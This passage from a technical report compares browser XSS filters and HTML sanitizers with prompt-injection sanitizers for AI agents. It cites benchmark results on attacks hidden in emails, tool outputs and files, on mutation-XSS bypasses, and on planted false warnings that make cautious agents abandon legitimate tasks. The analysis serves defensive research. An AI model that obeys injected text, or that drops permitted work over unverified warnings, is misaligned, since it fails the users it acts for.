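Ross also said that the attack scenarios applied to every browser with an XSS filter. Bates and colleagues, who had designed Chrome's filter, disagreed about parse tree divergence. Their filter examined a page after parsing and refused to run suspect scripts. It had other problems, but it couldn't cause parse tree divergence because it didn't alter the page's text. The problem therefore came from editing text before the browser had interpreted it, and a filter could look for the same attacks without doing that.

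### Collapse into an unsafe value

CWE-182, "Collapse of Data into Unsafe Value", is an entry in MITRE's catalogue of common software weaknesses. It covers filters that reduce their input to something dangerous. In the simplest case, a filter deletes a forbidden string once, and the characters on either side join to form the same string. For example, a filter that deletes "cat" once from "cacatt" leaves "cat". If the software behind the filter would have ignored "cacatt" as meaningless, the filter has created the problem.

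Internet Explorer 8 replaced characters instead of deleting them, and the CIRCL entry for the first flaw gives its type only as "other". The flaw is better seen as a close relative of CWE-182, because in both cases the next program receives different text from what the filter checked.

The usual remedy is to run the filter on its own output until a pass changes nothing. A second pass over the example would remove the remaining "cat". If a filter only deletes, this process must end, because each change makes the text shorter. A filter that rewrites could alternate between two versions forever, so it needs a maximum number of passes and a rule for what to do if the text is still changing at that limit.

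Rechecking works only if the filter can recognise the danger its edit created. When the text stops changing, the filter has found nothing more to fix, but the program that receives the text may still read it in a harmful way. In Internet Explorer 8, the page no longer matched the signature at the point where the filter had inserted its "#", so another pass with the same signature would have left the dangerous edit in place.

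Blocking the whole item avoids the problem, because there is then no edited version for the next program to misread.

### What tests of agent sanitizers have measured

The agent sanitizers SIC and PISanitizer make repeated passes to catch injections that an earlier pass left behind. A later pass could also catch an instruction that an edit had accidentally created, if the filter detected it.

#### Malicious code without its instructions

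The CommandSans experiments provide the clearest evidence that a cleaned text can still be dangerous. Das and colleagues tested their sanitizer with GPT-4o as the agent model on BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables, news articles and programming questions with malicious instructions hidden in them.

| Defence | ASR, email questions | ASR, code questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5% | 35.5% |
| Detector that blocks | 6.5% | 37.5% |
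| CommandSans | 5.5% | 35.0% |
| CommandSans, stronger version | 18.5% | 33.0% |

CommandSans stopped most of the email attacks but had almost no effect on the code questions. The blocking detector did two points worse than no defence on the code questions, which is probably chance, so the small improvements from CommandSans may be chance too. Das and colleagues inspected the code cases and found that the sanitizer had correctly neutralised the malicious instructions but left the accompanying malicious code in place.

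This was a bypass, since the code was in the text before the sanitizer ran and the attack success rate didn't rise. The sanitizer removed instructions addressed to an AI, as designed, but that wasn't enough to make the text safe. Repeated passes that look only for leftover instructions wouldn't help, because none remained.

#### Partly deleted instructions

CommandSans can also remove only part of an instruction. Das and colleagues compared its deletions with GPT-4's labels on tool outputs from AgentDojo. The weaker version deleted about 75% of the tokens that GPT-4 had marked as instructions, and the stronger version about 91%. Roughly 5% of the weaker version's deletions and 4% of the stronger version's were tokens that GPT-4 had not marked. These averages don't show whether the remaining words were harmless fragments, complete instructions or sentences with a new meaning.

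#### A higher attack success rate in the travel tests

In the paper's detailed AgentDojo tables, with GPT-4o as the agent and the weaker version of CommandSans as the defense, the ASR in the travel setting rose from 11.4% to 22.1%, equivalent to going from 16 to 31 successful attacks in 140 cases. The same version cut the ASR sharply in the workspace, banking and Slack settings. Utility under attack in the travel setting also fell, from 64.3% to 38.6%, although the agent did as well as before on travel tasks when nobody was attacking. Das and colleagues don't explain the rise in ASR.

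Taken at face value, 15 more attacks succeeded with the sanitizer than without it, so it must have enabled at least that many. There are good reasons for caution:

- The stronger version had the same ASR as no defence, 11.4%.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had lower rates in the travel setting with CommandSans than without it.
- The 140 cases combine 20 user tasks with 7 attacker goals, so they aren't independent. If GPT-4o became more willing to pursue just one of those goals, up to 20 results could change together.
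- An unusual result is more likely to turn up by chance somewhere in a table with this many entries.

The rise is worth investigating, but it doesn't show that the sanitizer created a vulnerability. Showing that would require rerunning the additional successful cases several times with the sanitizer on and off. None of the published CommandSans results shows an edit turning harmless content into an attack, as edits in Internet Explorer 8 did, but they don't rule it out, because Das and colleagues designed the experiments to measure how well the sanitizer stops known attacks.

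On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, they couldn't directly measure how the sanitizer affected the agent's behaviour, so they counted an attack as successful if the sanitizer failed to remove the injected text. This measure couldn't have detected harm caused by the removal itself, and would have counted such a case as a success for the defence.

#### Changes to legitimate text

Das and colleagues also checked how much legitimate text the sanitizer altered. They ran the sanitizer on SEP, a benchmark of texts with a planted instruction or question, and compared its output with the clean originals. For both versions of CommandSans, 82% of the outputs matched the originals exactly.

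These figures probably describe texts with no attack in them. A third sanitizer in the same test let 65% of attacks succeed, yet 95% of its outputs matched the clean originals, which would be impossible if those outputs still contained planted instructions. If so, CommandSans altered nearly one in five harmless texts.

The alterations weren't all small. ROUGE-L, a score for how much of the word sequence two texts share, is 1 for identical texts. It averaged 0.95 for the weaker version of CommandSans and 0.92 for the stronger one. Since 82% of the texts were identical to the originals, the altered ones must have averaged about 0.7 and 0.55. AgentDojo's utility figures show no comparable damage, so SEP's texts may contain more wording that looks like an instruction than AgentDojo's do.

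Similarity scores are also a poor guide to changes in meaning. Deleting one short word can reverse the meaning of a long passage and hardly affect the score. The problem is greater for sanitizers that rewrite the text, such as the Tool-Output Firewall, because they can also alter details, and one wrong digit in a payment amount would barely lower the score. A useful test of those systems would check such details against the original and count omissions separately from substitutions.

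## When attackers trigger deletion or blocking

Chrome's XSS Auditor avoided the flaw in Internet Explorer 8's filter by letting the browser parse a page before stopping any scripts. But an outsider could still use the Auditor to remove a chosen script from someone else's page. Google switched to blocking whole pages, which leaked information about them, then went back to removing scripts a few months before abandoning the Auditor in 2019. Agent sanitizers also delete text they should have kept, but it is less clear whether an outsider can cause this deliberately.

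### How the Auditor matched requests to pages

Chrome introduced the Auditor in 2010 to stop reflected XSS, the same kind of attack that Internet Explorer's filter targeted. Lekies, Stock and Johns, in *A tale of the weaknesses of current client-side XSS filtering*, a paper for the 2014 Black Hat conference, set out how it worked:

1. The Auditor decoded the web address and any form data in the request. If these contained no quotation marks or angle brackets, it assumed that there was no attack and did nothing more.
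2. Otherwise, as the browser parsed the page, the Auditor examined each part that could run code, such as a script or an attribute that runs code when the visitor clicks on something.
3. It searched the request for the same text. If it found a match, it replaced the suspect part with something harmless, such as an empty string, and let the rest of the page load.

The Auditor checked only places where code could run, so a page that displayed code as text didn't trigger it. But the Chromium Projects' *XSS Auditor*, the filter's design document, acknowledges a more basic limit. The Auditor could detect that the same script was in both the request and the page, but not whether the site had echoed it from the request or its developers had written it. The browser has no access to what happens on a site's server.

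Anyone can read the scripts on a public page, so an outsider could copy one into a link to that page. When a visitor followed the link, the Auditor would find the script in both the link and the page, and remove it from the page. The outsider wouldn't need a flaw in the site or a way to add text to the page.

### Removing a script the site needed

Frederik Braun, in *Chrome switching the XSSAuditor to filter mode re-enables old attack*, describes how this could harm a site without XSS holes. The site's page loads a security library, then runs a second script that relies on it. An attacker's page embeds the site in a frame, using a web address that contains a copy of the markup that loads the library. The site ignores the extra text, but the Auditor finds the same markup in the address and the page and stops the library from loading. The second script then runs without the library's protection.

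The library would have loaded normally with the Auditor switched off, so the filter created the vulnerability. Braun and Mario Heiderich had already described the problem in a 2013 white paper, and the same trick had worked in Internet Explorer some years earlier. Klein had raised a similar worry about Microsoft's filter in 2008. Removing scripts selectively can be worse than switching them all off, which may only break the page. If only the protective script is removed, the others still run without its protection.

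A security researcher known as terjanq later exploited the same weakness in a hacking competition, according to The Daily Swig, a security news site. The target website used a script to check outside text for danger. He couldn't get the Auditor to remove that script, but he got it to remove a library the script needed. The check then failed, and the text he had inserted ran as code.

### What blocking revealed

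Since 2010, Chrome had by default removed individual scripts when the Auditor found a match. Mike West, who worked on Chrome, proposed in *Intent to Ship* (October 2016) that it block the whole page instead. He called filtering "in some ways the worst of all possible worlds", because it let an attacker disable specific scripts on a page whose developers didn't know this could happen. Some of Google's security team wanted to remove the Auditor, but West disagreed.

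Artur Janc of Google supported the change from experience. For many years, Google had set almost all its applications to request blocking, but in a few places where it had forgotten, Internet Explorer's filtering had exposed the applications to XSS. The filter had therefore made real services vulnerable, although Microsoft had no reports of attacks on customers when it fixed the first flaw.

The change seemed unlikely to break many pages. In a week of data from a test version of Chrome, the Auditor had removed scripts in roughly three to seven of every million page views, depending on how Chrome counted them. One participant in the discussion had also scanned the million most popular websites and found about 57,000 that sent the relevant setting, of which about 93% had it set to block. The developers approved West's proposal that month, and it took effect in Chrome 57.

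Blocking the whole page stopped attackers from disabling one script and leaving the others. But Chrome's decision to block a page depended on the page's contents, and other sites could sometimes detect the block. In the attack the Chromium Projects describe, a malicious site opened another site's page in a frame and included a guess at some of the page's text in the request. If Chrome blocked the page, the guess was right. Otherwise, the attacker could try another.

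The page might hold private information, such as the visitor's customer number, and the Auditor let attackers get around the browser's usual protection for it. The attack worked only on certain kinds of page, and Google closed most, but not all, of the known ways for an outside site to detect a block. Making the Auditor better at recognising scripts would not have helped, because the leak came from matches it detected correctly.

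In 2019, Chrome 74 went back to removing individual scripts. The Daily Swig linked the decision to new research on these leaks, while *XSS Auditor*, a post by the security company Acunetix, attributed it to many false positives. Both may have contributed, but the leaks seem more likely to be the main reason, because Google later cited them when explaining why it dropped the Auditor, and in 2016 West could not remember any reports of false positives.

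The return to filtering, which prompted both Braun's post and terjanq's demonstration, also brought back the attacks that blocking had stopped. According to terjanq, some of the leaks continued, so visitors faced both the attacks and the leaks.

### The evidence that it stopped attacks

Ross had argued that Internet Explorer's filter was worth the risk. The evidence for a similar defence of the Auditor was weak.

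Lekies and colleagues found 17 flaws in the Auditor, most of them in how it compared text. To test how much the flaws mattered on real websites, they used a modified browser that tracked text from sources an attacker could control, such as the web address, to places where it could run as code. They found 1,602 vulnerabilities on 958 of the 10,000 most popular domains. A program then used the details of each vulnerability to generate an attack designed to avoid the Auditor. The attacks succeeded on the first attempt against 73% of the vulnerabilities and on 81% of the domains.

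However, all of these were DOM-based XSS, in which scripts already on the page mishandle outside text inside the visitor's browser. The Auditor was designed mainly to catch text that a site's server had copied into the page, not this kind of attack. Lekies and colleagues expected many of the flaws to apply there too, but left that for later work. Their figures show that the Auditor gave little protection against DOM-based XSS, a common kind, but are only indirect evidence about the kind it was meant to stop.

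Google's own experience is more relevant. Security Boulevard (2019) quotes Eduardo Vela Nava, a Google security engineer who had helped find the flaw in Internet Explorer 8. He said in 2018 that his colleagues had spent three months surveying every internal XSS bug that triggered the Auditor and had bypassed it in every case. They had seen no evidence that it stopped any XSS. It had also become harder to persuade developers to fix their bugs, because the browser reported that it had stopped the attack.

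The survey tested what a skilled attacker could do, so the Auditor may still have stopped careless attackers. Chrome's counts of removed scripts couldn't show whether it did, because they didn't separate attacks from harmless matches.

### Why the browsers dropped their filters

Google announced on 15 July 2019 that it would remove the Auditor. Sepez cited bypasses, leaks that had proven difficult to fix completely, legitimate sites that the Auditor had stopped from working, and the problem that "once detected, there's nothing good to do". That last reason fits the history of the Auditor's defaults, since removing the suspect script let outsiders disable parts of a page, and blocking the page revealed its contents to them.

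In the same discussion, Eric Lawrence distinguished accidental false positives from ones that an attacker had crafted to find out whether a page contained particular text. West had based his 2016 proposal partly on the rarity of accidental ones. That rarity was a reasonable guide to how many pages blocking would break, but not to how often attackers could produce a match on purpose. West approved the removal with some regret, citing the leaks. Google disabled the Auditor on 5 August and removed it from Chrome 78.

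Microsoft had removed the equivalent filter from Edge in 2018. WebKit, the browser engine behind Safari, kept the Auditor longer. In September 2021, Apple's Brent Fulgham (2021) announced in *Intent to Remove* that WebKit would remove it too, because maintaining it took far more work than its "small (perhaps nonexistent) benefit" justified. He noted that other browsers had moved to newer defences such as Content Security Policy, which lets a site specify which scripts the browser may run, so the browser doesn't have to guess from the request whether a script is legitimate.

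### When agent sanitizers delete text a task needs

Accidental deletions appear more common with agent sanitizers than they were with the Auditor, although the figures vary widely with the kind of text.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues report no false positives for their Tool-Output Firewall, which rewrites every tool output. Yet even when nobody was attacking, the firewall lowered GPT-4o's average task completion on AgentDojo from 83% to 74%. Nine tasks suffered in at least two of three runs. In two of them, the firewall had removed information the agent needed. The researchers attributed the other seven to mistakes by the agent, because the necessary information was still there.

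The two deletions show that useful text can be lost even when the false positive rate is zero. The other seven cases are ambiguous. The agent had the information but did worse with the rewritten version than with the original, so the new wording may have contributed.

*Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that a multi-layer defence wrongly flagged or filtered 5.7% of harmless retrieved texts. Most of these contained language that resembled instructions, as in technical documentation that describes system commands. Agents that write software or manage computers read a lot of such documentation, so their error rate may be higher than this average.

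#### Tasks that depend on instructions in files

*No More, No Less* tests this situation directly with a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. Each user request leaves out some necessary information, which is in a file or other material that the agent is likely to read while working, next to an irrelevant instruction that it should ignore. In one task, the user wants missing records recovered from a database. The missing information is that the database's log is corrupted and needs fixing, and the irrelevant instruction is to save the operating-system kernel's version to a file.

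The sanitizer SIC rewrites text and then checks it for leftover instructions. In a test with GPT-5.4 mini as the agent, SIC reduced the share of runs in which the agent carried out the irrelevant instruction from 65% to 3%. But the share of tasks the agent completed also fell, from 36% to 1%, because SIC removed the useful notes along with the irrelevant ones. SIC also halts the agent if its checks fail, which would prevent it from completing some tasks.

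This test was hard for a sanitizer because the researchers designed tasks that the agent could rarely complete without the note, and many real tasks don't depend on such notes. The irrelevant instructions were also harmless, so ignoring them mattered less than ignoring an attack. Even so, the result shows a sanitizer can score almost perfectly on the measure it was built to improve while making the agent nearly useless.

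The loss was avoidable. Claude Opus 4.7, with no added defence, ignored 94% of the irrelevant instructions it saw and still completed 77% of the tasks where it saw the useful note, counting only tasks it could do when given full instructions. Task Shield, a defence that checks instructions and actions against the user's goal, also did well with GPT-5.4 mini, which carried out 7% of the irrelevant instructions and completed 33% of the tasks. It did worse with two other models, probably because it relies on the agent's own model to judge relevance.

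#### Legitimate text that looks like fraud

Fixed rules can also remove useful text. SPILLWAY, the defence by Lim and colleagues, combines a sanitizer with a check on where actions go. It deletes any claim in a tool output that a payee's account has changed, along with the new account number. Fraudsters often make such claims, but so do suppliers who have changed banks, and the wording may be identical.

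SPILLWAY keeps a record of the text it removes and uses it when reviewing actions. Its rules block some legitimate payments and messages. A language model can reverse many of those decisions, but not when the recipient appears in the removed text. If the sanitizer has deleted a genuine change of account, the user will probably have to supply the new number themselves. That inconvenience seems reasonable if it avoids payments to fraudsters, as long as the user learns why the payment failed.

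### Has anyone triggered a deletion on purpose?

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have publicly demonstrated an attack that makes an agent sanitizer delete genuine content. The closest published work is on attacks that make a system refuse or stop.

*LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) showed that attackers could exploit false positives in language-model safeguards to block legitimate users' requests. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that agent guardrails built on language models are vulnerable to denial-of-service attacks.

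*When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on attacks that make an agent stop working by giving it a false reason for caution. Xiao placed invented warnings in documents and other text that outsiders might write. The official records still showed that the task was fine, so a careful agent could have checked them and continued. Xiao tested three models on 51 tasks, with their normal prompt and with one that told them to put caution first. The table shows the share of tasks that each agent completed without the warning but failed with it.

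| Agent's model | Normal prompt | Caution-first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |

Gemini 3 Flash was the hardest model to stop under the normal prompt and the easiest under the cautious one. On tasks without a warning, it succeeded 96% of the time under both prompts, so the cautious prompt hadn't made it generally worse at the work. With the warning present, it succeeded under the normal prompt and failed under the cautious one in 41 of the 51 tasks, and the reverse never happened. GPT-5.4's results are harder to interpret because the cautious prompt also reduced its success on tasks without a warning, from 88% to 71%.

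The Gemini result closely resembles a vulnerability created by a filter, since most of the successful attacks worked only because of an added safety measure. With one run per task, chance could account for a few of the changes, but hardly for 41 in the same direction. However, the safety measure was an instruction to the agent, and no component deleted or blocked any text. The experiment therefore shows that outsiders can exploit an agent's caution, but it does not show that they can exploit a sanitizer.

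Xiao also tried telling agents to check a warning against official records or the underlying content before acting on it. On 15 document tasks with a false warning, this raised Gemini's success rate from 13% under the caution-first prompt to 100%, and GPT-5.4's from 33% to 73%. These agents had accurate labels showing how far to trust each source, and a real system would need a way to produce them. In a few small tests, agents given this instruction sometimes disclosed information that really was confidential.

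An agent that reads a doubtful warning can check it against the records, but if a sanitizer has already deleted a genuine warning, the agent may not know there was anything to check.

### What outsiders can influence and observe

Outsiders could misuse the Auditor's filter mode because they could influence what it matched. Agent sanitizers seem even more exposed to this, since outsiders write much of the text they examine. But attackers gain little by getting a sanitizer to delete their own words. In Braun's case, the attacker's text caused the Auditor to remove a script written by the site.

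A similar problem could arise for agents only if one person's text affected what a sanitizer did to another person's. This can't happen if the filter judges each passage separately and removes only that passage. It could happen if the filter considers the surrounding text or rewrites the whole output, but the published tests described here don't measure this. The risk also depends on whether the agent is reading text by many people, such as a page of comments, or by one person, such as an ordinary email.

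Developers can limit the harm by keeping important checks independent of the edited text. SPILLWAY compiles its list of known recipients from the unsanitized tool outputs, so a mistaken deletion can't remove a recipient from the list. Braun's imaginary site lacked this separation because its protection was one of the scripts that the Auditor could remove.

The leak from block mode instead required that the filter's decision depend on something private and that the outsider be able to see the result. Many agent sanitizers compare untrusted text only with fixed rules or patterns learned in training, so their decisions reveal nothing about the user. Some, including the Tool-Output Firewall, also use the user's task, which may well be private.

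Attackers usually have a harder time seeing the result with agents than they did with Chrome. In Chrome, the attacker's own web page could detect whether a frame had loaded and then try another guess. An outsider who emails someone's agent can't see what the sanitizer removed, and may learn only whether the agent replied. A missing reply is weak evidence, because an agent can fail to reply for many reasons. The outsider learns more if the agent regularly acts where they can see it, for example by posting in public or visiting their website.

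Refused actions can also leak information. Lim and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Mohammad Hossein Chinaei on leaks through the feedback an agent receives when a system denies a tool call. The agent's later actions may depend on that feedback and can carry information to someone the user has legitimately chosen to contact. SPILLWAY would allow such an action because it checks the action's destination, not what led the agent to take it.

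## How HTML sanitizers are bypassed when markup is parsed twice

HTML sanitizers avoid the guesswork of Chrome's Auditor because a website's developers know which text came from outsiders and can clean it without touching their own scripts. But a sanitizer normally returns text, which the visitor's browser then parses again. If the browser builds a different page from the one the sanitizer checked, an attack can get through even though the sanitizer removed everything it recognised as dangerous.

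### From text to tree and back

A typical sanitizer protects a page in four steps:

1. It parses the outsider's HTML into a tree. Each heading, link or picture becomes a node, attached to the element that contains it.
2. It goes through the tree and removes any nodes and attributes that the site doesn't allow.
3. It writes the remaining tree out as text, which programmers call serialization.
4. The site puts this text into a page, and the browser parses it into a new tree.

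The safety check happens in step 2, but the visitor's browser uses only the tree from step 4, so the check is reliable only if both trees have the same meaning.

A site that needs to show only plain text can avoid the problem by encoding the text. Encoding replaces characters such as angle brackets with codes that a browser displays as the original characters but doesn't read as markup.

The two trees can differ even if the sanitizer and the browser use the same parser. WHATWG's *Parsing HTML documents*, part of the official HTML standard, acknowledges that a tree may change when it is written out and parsed again. Some changes are trivial, such as the loss of a blank line at the start of preformatted text. Others affect how a page works. HTML doesn't allow one form inside another, but certain misplaced tags produce a nested form anyway. After a second parse, the inner form is gone and its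 input box belongs to the outer form. WHATWG warns that such differences can allow XSS because, for example, a font name in the first tree can become a script in the second.

The nested form exists because browsers correct errors. An XML parser rejects a malformed document, but browsers try to display every page, and the HTML standard specifies how they should repair bad markup. For example, if a table contains something that doesn't belong there, the browser moves it in front of the table. Such repairs can produce trees that no correct HTML describes, and those trees are especially likely to change on a second parse. The repairs also make sanitizers hard to write, because a sanitizer's parser has to reproduce every one.

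The meaning of a tag also depends on where it is. Browsers treat everything inside some elements, such as a style block, as plain text until they reach the closing tag. Drawings and mathematical formulas embedded in a page follow their own rules, so the same tag can have a different meaning inside a formula. A sanitizer that doesn't track these rules may pass on what it considers harmless text, which the browser may then read as markup.

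### The first systematic study

*mXSS Attacks* (Heiderich, Schwenk and colleagues, 2013) gave the name mutation XSS to attacks in which the browser itself turns harmless markup into a script. The cause was innerHTML, a feature that lets a page's scripts read or replace part of the page as text. Reading serializes the browser's tree of page elements into text, and writing parses the text again. Each browser tidied the markup differently along the way.

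The researchers described seven kinds of mutation, only one of which was already known. A user had reported the known one in 2006 as a fault in a browser's print preview, and in 2007 a researcher named Hasegawa showed that it was a security problem. When an image's description contained a certain punctuation mark, the browser wrote the description out without the quotation marks around it. On the next parse, part of the description became an attribute that could run code.

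Heiderich and colleagues tested HTML Purifier, htmlLawed, AntiSamy, jSoup, kses and several commercial sanitizers, and found all of them vulnerable. The sanitizers parsed the markup correctly and found nothing dangerous, because the markup only became dangerous when the browser changed it. To catch these attacks, a sanitizer would have had to simulate the mutations of all three major browser families. A much stricter sanitizer might have been safe, but it would have broken many legitimate pages.

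Nearly every webmail service the researchers examined was vulnerable, including Hotmail and Yahoo! Mail. Opening a malicious message was usually safe, but clicking "Reply" could start the attack, because the service used innerHTML to copy the message into the reply. About a third of the 10,000 most popular sites also used innerHTML in potentially vulnerable ways, but it is harder to say how many were at risk, because a site was in danger only if it handled outsiders' text in those ways.

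These attacks count as bypasses in this report because, without a sanitizer, the same messages would have mutated in the same way and much simpler attacks would also have worked.

Browser makers fixed several of the mutations, and HTML Purifier gained rules to avoid others. One fix added a space to the end of an attribute's value, which made the browser keep the quotation marks. The researchers also wrote an 820-byte script that replaced the browser's method of converting a page back to text with a stricter, XML-based one. In a test on 5,000 web addresses, pages took a median of 26% longer to load with the script. Variable network delays make that figure unreliable, and most pages slowed down much less in tests without a network.

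### Eleven sanitizers and 12 million test fragments

Later attacks relied less on faults in browsers and more on parser differentials, meaning differences between the sanitizer's parser and the browser's. Klein and Johns, in *Parse Me, Baby, One More Time* (2024), measured how common these were in sanitizers that run on websites' servers. (This is David Klein, not the Amit Klein who reviewed Microsoft's filter.)

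The researchers built a program that starts with simple markup that runs a script, then surrounds it with HTML that is difficult to parse. For this material, they picked 47 tags with complicated parsing rules from the HTML standard. The program applied up to 25 changes to each fragment, drawn from 23 kinds of change, and produced 12 million different fragments.

The researchers then ran every fragment through eleven sanitizers written in five programming languages. Where possible, they tested each sanitizer with both its default settings and permissive ones that allowed all the tags in the experiment. They loaded any output that might still be dangerous into Chromium, Firefox and WebKit to see whether the script ran.

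They also compared the tree that each sanitizer built with the one that the browser built from the same fragment. They listed the path from the top of each tree to every end point, and calculated:

similarity = paths in both trees / different paths in the two trees combined

A score of 1 means that the trees are the same, at least by this measure.

| Sanitizer | Similarity to Chrome's tree | Fragments that ran a script, default settings | Fragments that ran a script, permissive settings |
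|---|---|---|---|
| rgrove/sanitize | 0.94 | 0 | 2,178 |
| HtmlSanitizer | 0.90 | 0 | 966 |
| DOMPurify with an older parser | 0.88 | 31 | 154 |
| DOMPurify with a newer parser | 0.87 | 0 | 341 |
| AntiSamy | 0.58 | 7 | 2,116 |
| Typo3 html-sanitizer | 0.52 | 4,754 | 52,214 |
| JSoup | 0.51 | 0 | 13,265 |
| google-caja-sanitizer | 0.50 | 5,354 | Not tested |
| sanitize-html | 0.39 | 0 | 0 |
| sanitizer | 0.36 | 4,971 | Not tested |
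| loofah | 0.22 | 0 | Not tested |
| HtmlRuleSanitizer | 0.15 | 5,080 | 34,384 |

Klein and Johns bypassed nine of the eleven sanitizers, six of them with default settings. The counts of successful fragments are a poor way to rank the sanitizers, because thousands of fragments may exploit the same flaw. Even the worst configuration stopped most of the 855,290 fragments that ran a script when no sanitizer was used, but an attacker needs only one that works.

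#### Why they failed

All eleven sanitizers made mistakes with elements whose contents are plain text, and none correctly implemented the rules for entering and leaving SVG drawings and MathML formulas. Four of the sixteen bypasses that the researchers describe individually were caused by the `<noscript>` element, which holds the content a page shows when scripts are switched off. A browser with scripts switched on treats that content as text, but many sanitizers parse it as markup. Masato Kinugawa used this discrepancy in 2019 to bypass the protection on Google's search page. His bypass was publicized, but evidently not every sanitizer developer heard about it.

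A more accurate parser did not guarantee safety. The sanitizer with the highest similarity score, rgrove/sanitize, was vulnerable with permissive settings, while sanitize-html and loofah had low scores and no known bypass. The difference was that these two consistently encoded text in their output, so if they mistook markup for text, the browser would read it as text too. Klein and Johns found that encoding all text and attribute values would have prevented 14 of the 16 bypasses.

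This safety has a drawback, because a sanitizer that misreads a page may remove or alter harmless content. For example, sanitize-html deletes everything inside a text box. A sanitizer with no known bypass also isn't necessarily secure, since the experiment used only a few basic ways to run a script and left out attacks that mix HTML with style rules or program code.

#### Browsers that disagree

Following the HTML standard exactly isn't enough either, because browsers sometimes depart from it. When a script inserted HTML into a page, Firefox handled some embedded drawings differently from Chromium, so a fragment that was harmless in Chromium could run a script in Firefox. Klein and Johns used this difference to bypass HtmlSanitizer for Firefox users. HtmlSanitizer's developers could add a workaround for Firefox, but that would make the output worse for everyone else.

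A sanitizer on a server doesn't know which browser the visitor uses or exactly where the site will put the cleaned text. Klein and Johns conclude that such a sanitizer can't be both accurate and secure. Their results support this for sites that accept a wide range of HTML. Accuracy and security conflict less on a site that allows only a few simple tags, because fewer complicated parsing rules apply.

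### When sanitizing creates the attack

Klein and Johns also tested every fragment with and without sanitizing, which is necessary to identify vulnerabilities that a filter creates. They found 19,843 fragments that were harmless until a sanitizer processed them.

That is about 2% of all the fragments that ran a script in any test, but at least 15% of those that succeeded against a sanitizer. The 15% is a minimum because the table's counts, which add up to 125,815, include a fragment more than once if it got past several sanitizers. The fragments in this group would have failed on a site without a sanitizer. These proportions depend on how the program generated its fragments and are weak evidence of how often such attacks occur in practice, but they show that the problem wasn't confined to one strange input.

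Klein and Johns detail a bypass of DOMPurify, a popular JavaScript sanitizer that mostly runs in visitors' browsers. On a server, DOMPurify needs a separate library to parse HTML, and its manual recommends jsdom. The input contained encoded text that a browser would only have displayed, and DOMPurify correctly identified it as text and left it in place. But when jsdom version 19 wrote the parsed tree back out as HTML, it could decode that text and fail to encode it again. The output then contained markup that ran a script.

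The checking step had worked correctly, so a better list of forbidden tags would not have helped. jsdom's developers had already fixed the fault in version 20, but updating DOMPurify did not update jsdom, and some sites kept the vulnerable combination. Klein and Johns found this combination in projects from Mozilla and Grafana Labs, which have since fixed it.

Heiderich and colleagues cite earlier work on how sanitizers can create attacks. In that work, Hooimeijer and colleagues reported that for each of a large number of known XSS attacks, they could construct an input that sanitizing would turn into that attack.

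A website can also accidentally make sanitized text dangerous again by editing it. Sonar, a code-security company, calls this "desanitization." The sanitizer's output is safe, so the fault lies with the later edit. Sonar recommends not editing text after sanitizing it and displaying it in the context for which it was sanitized.

### Three DOMPurify flaws from 2026

Sanitizing HTML with DOMPurify is simpler in a visitor's browser than on a server because DOMPurify can use the browser's own parser, which removes most differences between parsers. But DOMPurify still returns text by default, and the browser has to parse that text again. Three flaws published under 2026 identifiers show that this second parse causes some problems but not all of them.

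#### Cleaned text in the wrong place

GCVE's *GHSA-H8R8-WCCR-V5F2* (March 2026) reported a mutation XSS flaw in DOMPurify and attributed it to "context switching after sanitization". DOMPurify had cleaned HTML assuming the site would put it in an ordinary part of the page, but the site put it inside an element whose contents browsers treat as plain text.

The browser then read the quotation marks in the cleaned HTML as plain text. If a quoted value contained what looked like the element's closing tag, the browser ended the element there and read what followed as markup.

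DOMPurify checked for closing tags hidden in attribute values, but the check left out five elements, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-0540*. Fluid Attacks, which employs one of the flaw's discoverers, lists version 3.3.2 as the fix in *DOMPurify mXSS via Re-Contextualization*. DOMPurify failed to remove something dangerous that was already in the attacker's text. If the site had inserted that text without cleaning it, the attacker could simply have closed the element and added a script.

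#### A check that worked only on text

Web frameworks such as Vue 2 run expressions between special brackets in a page as code. DOMPurify has an option to remove these expressions, but OSV's *CVE-2026-41239* (April 2026) describes a flaw in it. The option worked when DOMPurify returned text, but not when a developer asked for a DOM tree instead.

According to Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-41239*, DOMPurify removed expressions in two passes, and the first checked each piece of text in the tree separately. The text output was safe but the tree wasn't, so the protection must have depended on a step that DOMPurify ran only when producing text. The problem existed from version 1.0.10 until version 3.4.0 fixed it.

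The sanitizer again failed to remove something, but here a developer who avoided the second parse was worse off. Returning a tree is safer only if the sanitizer applies all its checks to that tree.

#### A removal that did nothing

DOMPurify can also clean an existing tree without producing text. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-49459* describes a flaw in this mode. An attacker could give an element inside a form the same name as one of the form's built-in properties. DOMPurify detected the clash and tried to remove the form by detaching it from its parent. But the form was at the top of the tree and had no parent, so the removal function did nothing and gave no error. The form stayed in place, along with any attributes that could run code.

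This flaw did not involve a second parse, so a design that eliminates serialization would not have prevented it. A final check of the finished tree might have caught it.

### Sanitizing inside the browser's parser

Browser makers have now built a sanitizer into the browser. In the usual approach, as Braun describes it in *Why the Sanitizer API is just setHTML()*, a library turns untrusted text into cleaned text, which the page then parses through innerHTML. The Sanitizer API replaces both steps with one command, setHTML(), which a developer calls on the part of the page that should receive the content, giving it the original, uncleaned text.

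The browser parses the text once, for the exact place in the page where it will go, removes unsafe content as it builds the tree, and puts that same tree into the page. The tree is never turned back into text, so no second parse can change it. Sanitizing also doesn't depend on predicting how another program will parse the markup, because the browser uses its own parser. WHATWG's *Dynamic markup insertion* explains that mutation XSS doesn't directly affect the API because it offers only functions that turn text into a tree.

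A sanitizer should edit content in the form that the receiving program will use, and the result should not be serialized again afterwards. Browsers allow this because they have a definite tree that a sanitizer can edit, but it is much less clear whether language models have any equivalent.

Mutation XSS can still return if developers read the cleaned tree back as text and parse it again, which WHATWG strongly discourages. The API also has a second set of methods, with "Unsafe" in their names, that remove nothing by default.

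Even the safe commands don't stop every attack. By default, they allow names that clash with a page's built-in properties, as in the DOMPurify form flaw, although a developer can configure them to remove such names. They can't reliably stop attacks in which harmless-looking markup causes a site's existing framework to run code. They also work only in the browser, so they don't protect a page that already contains an attacker's script when it arrives from the server.

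#### Browser support in 2026
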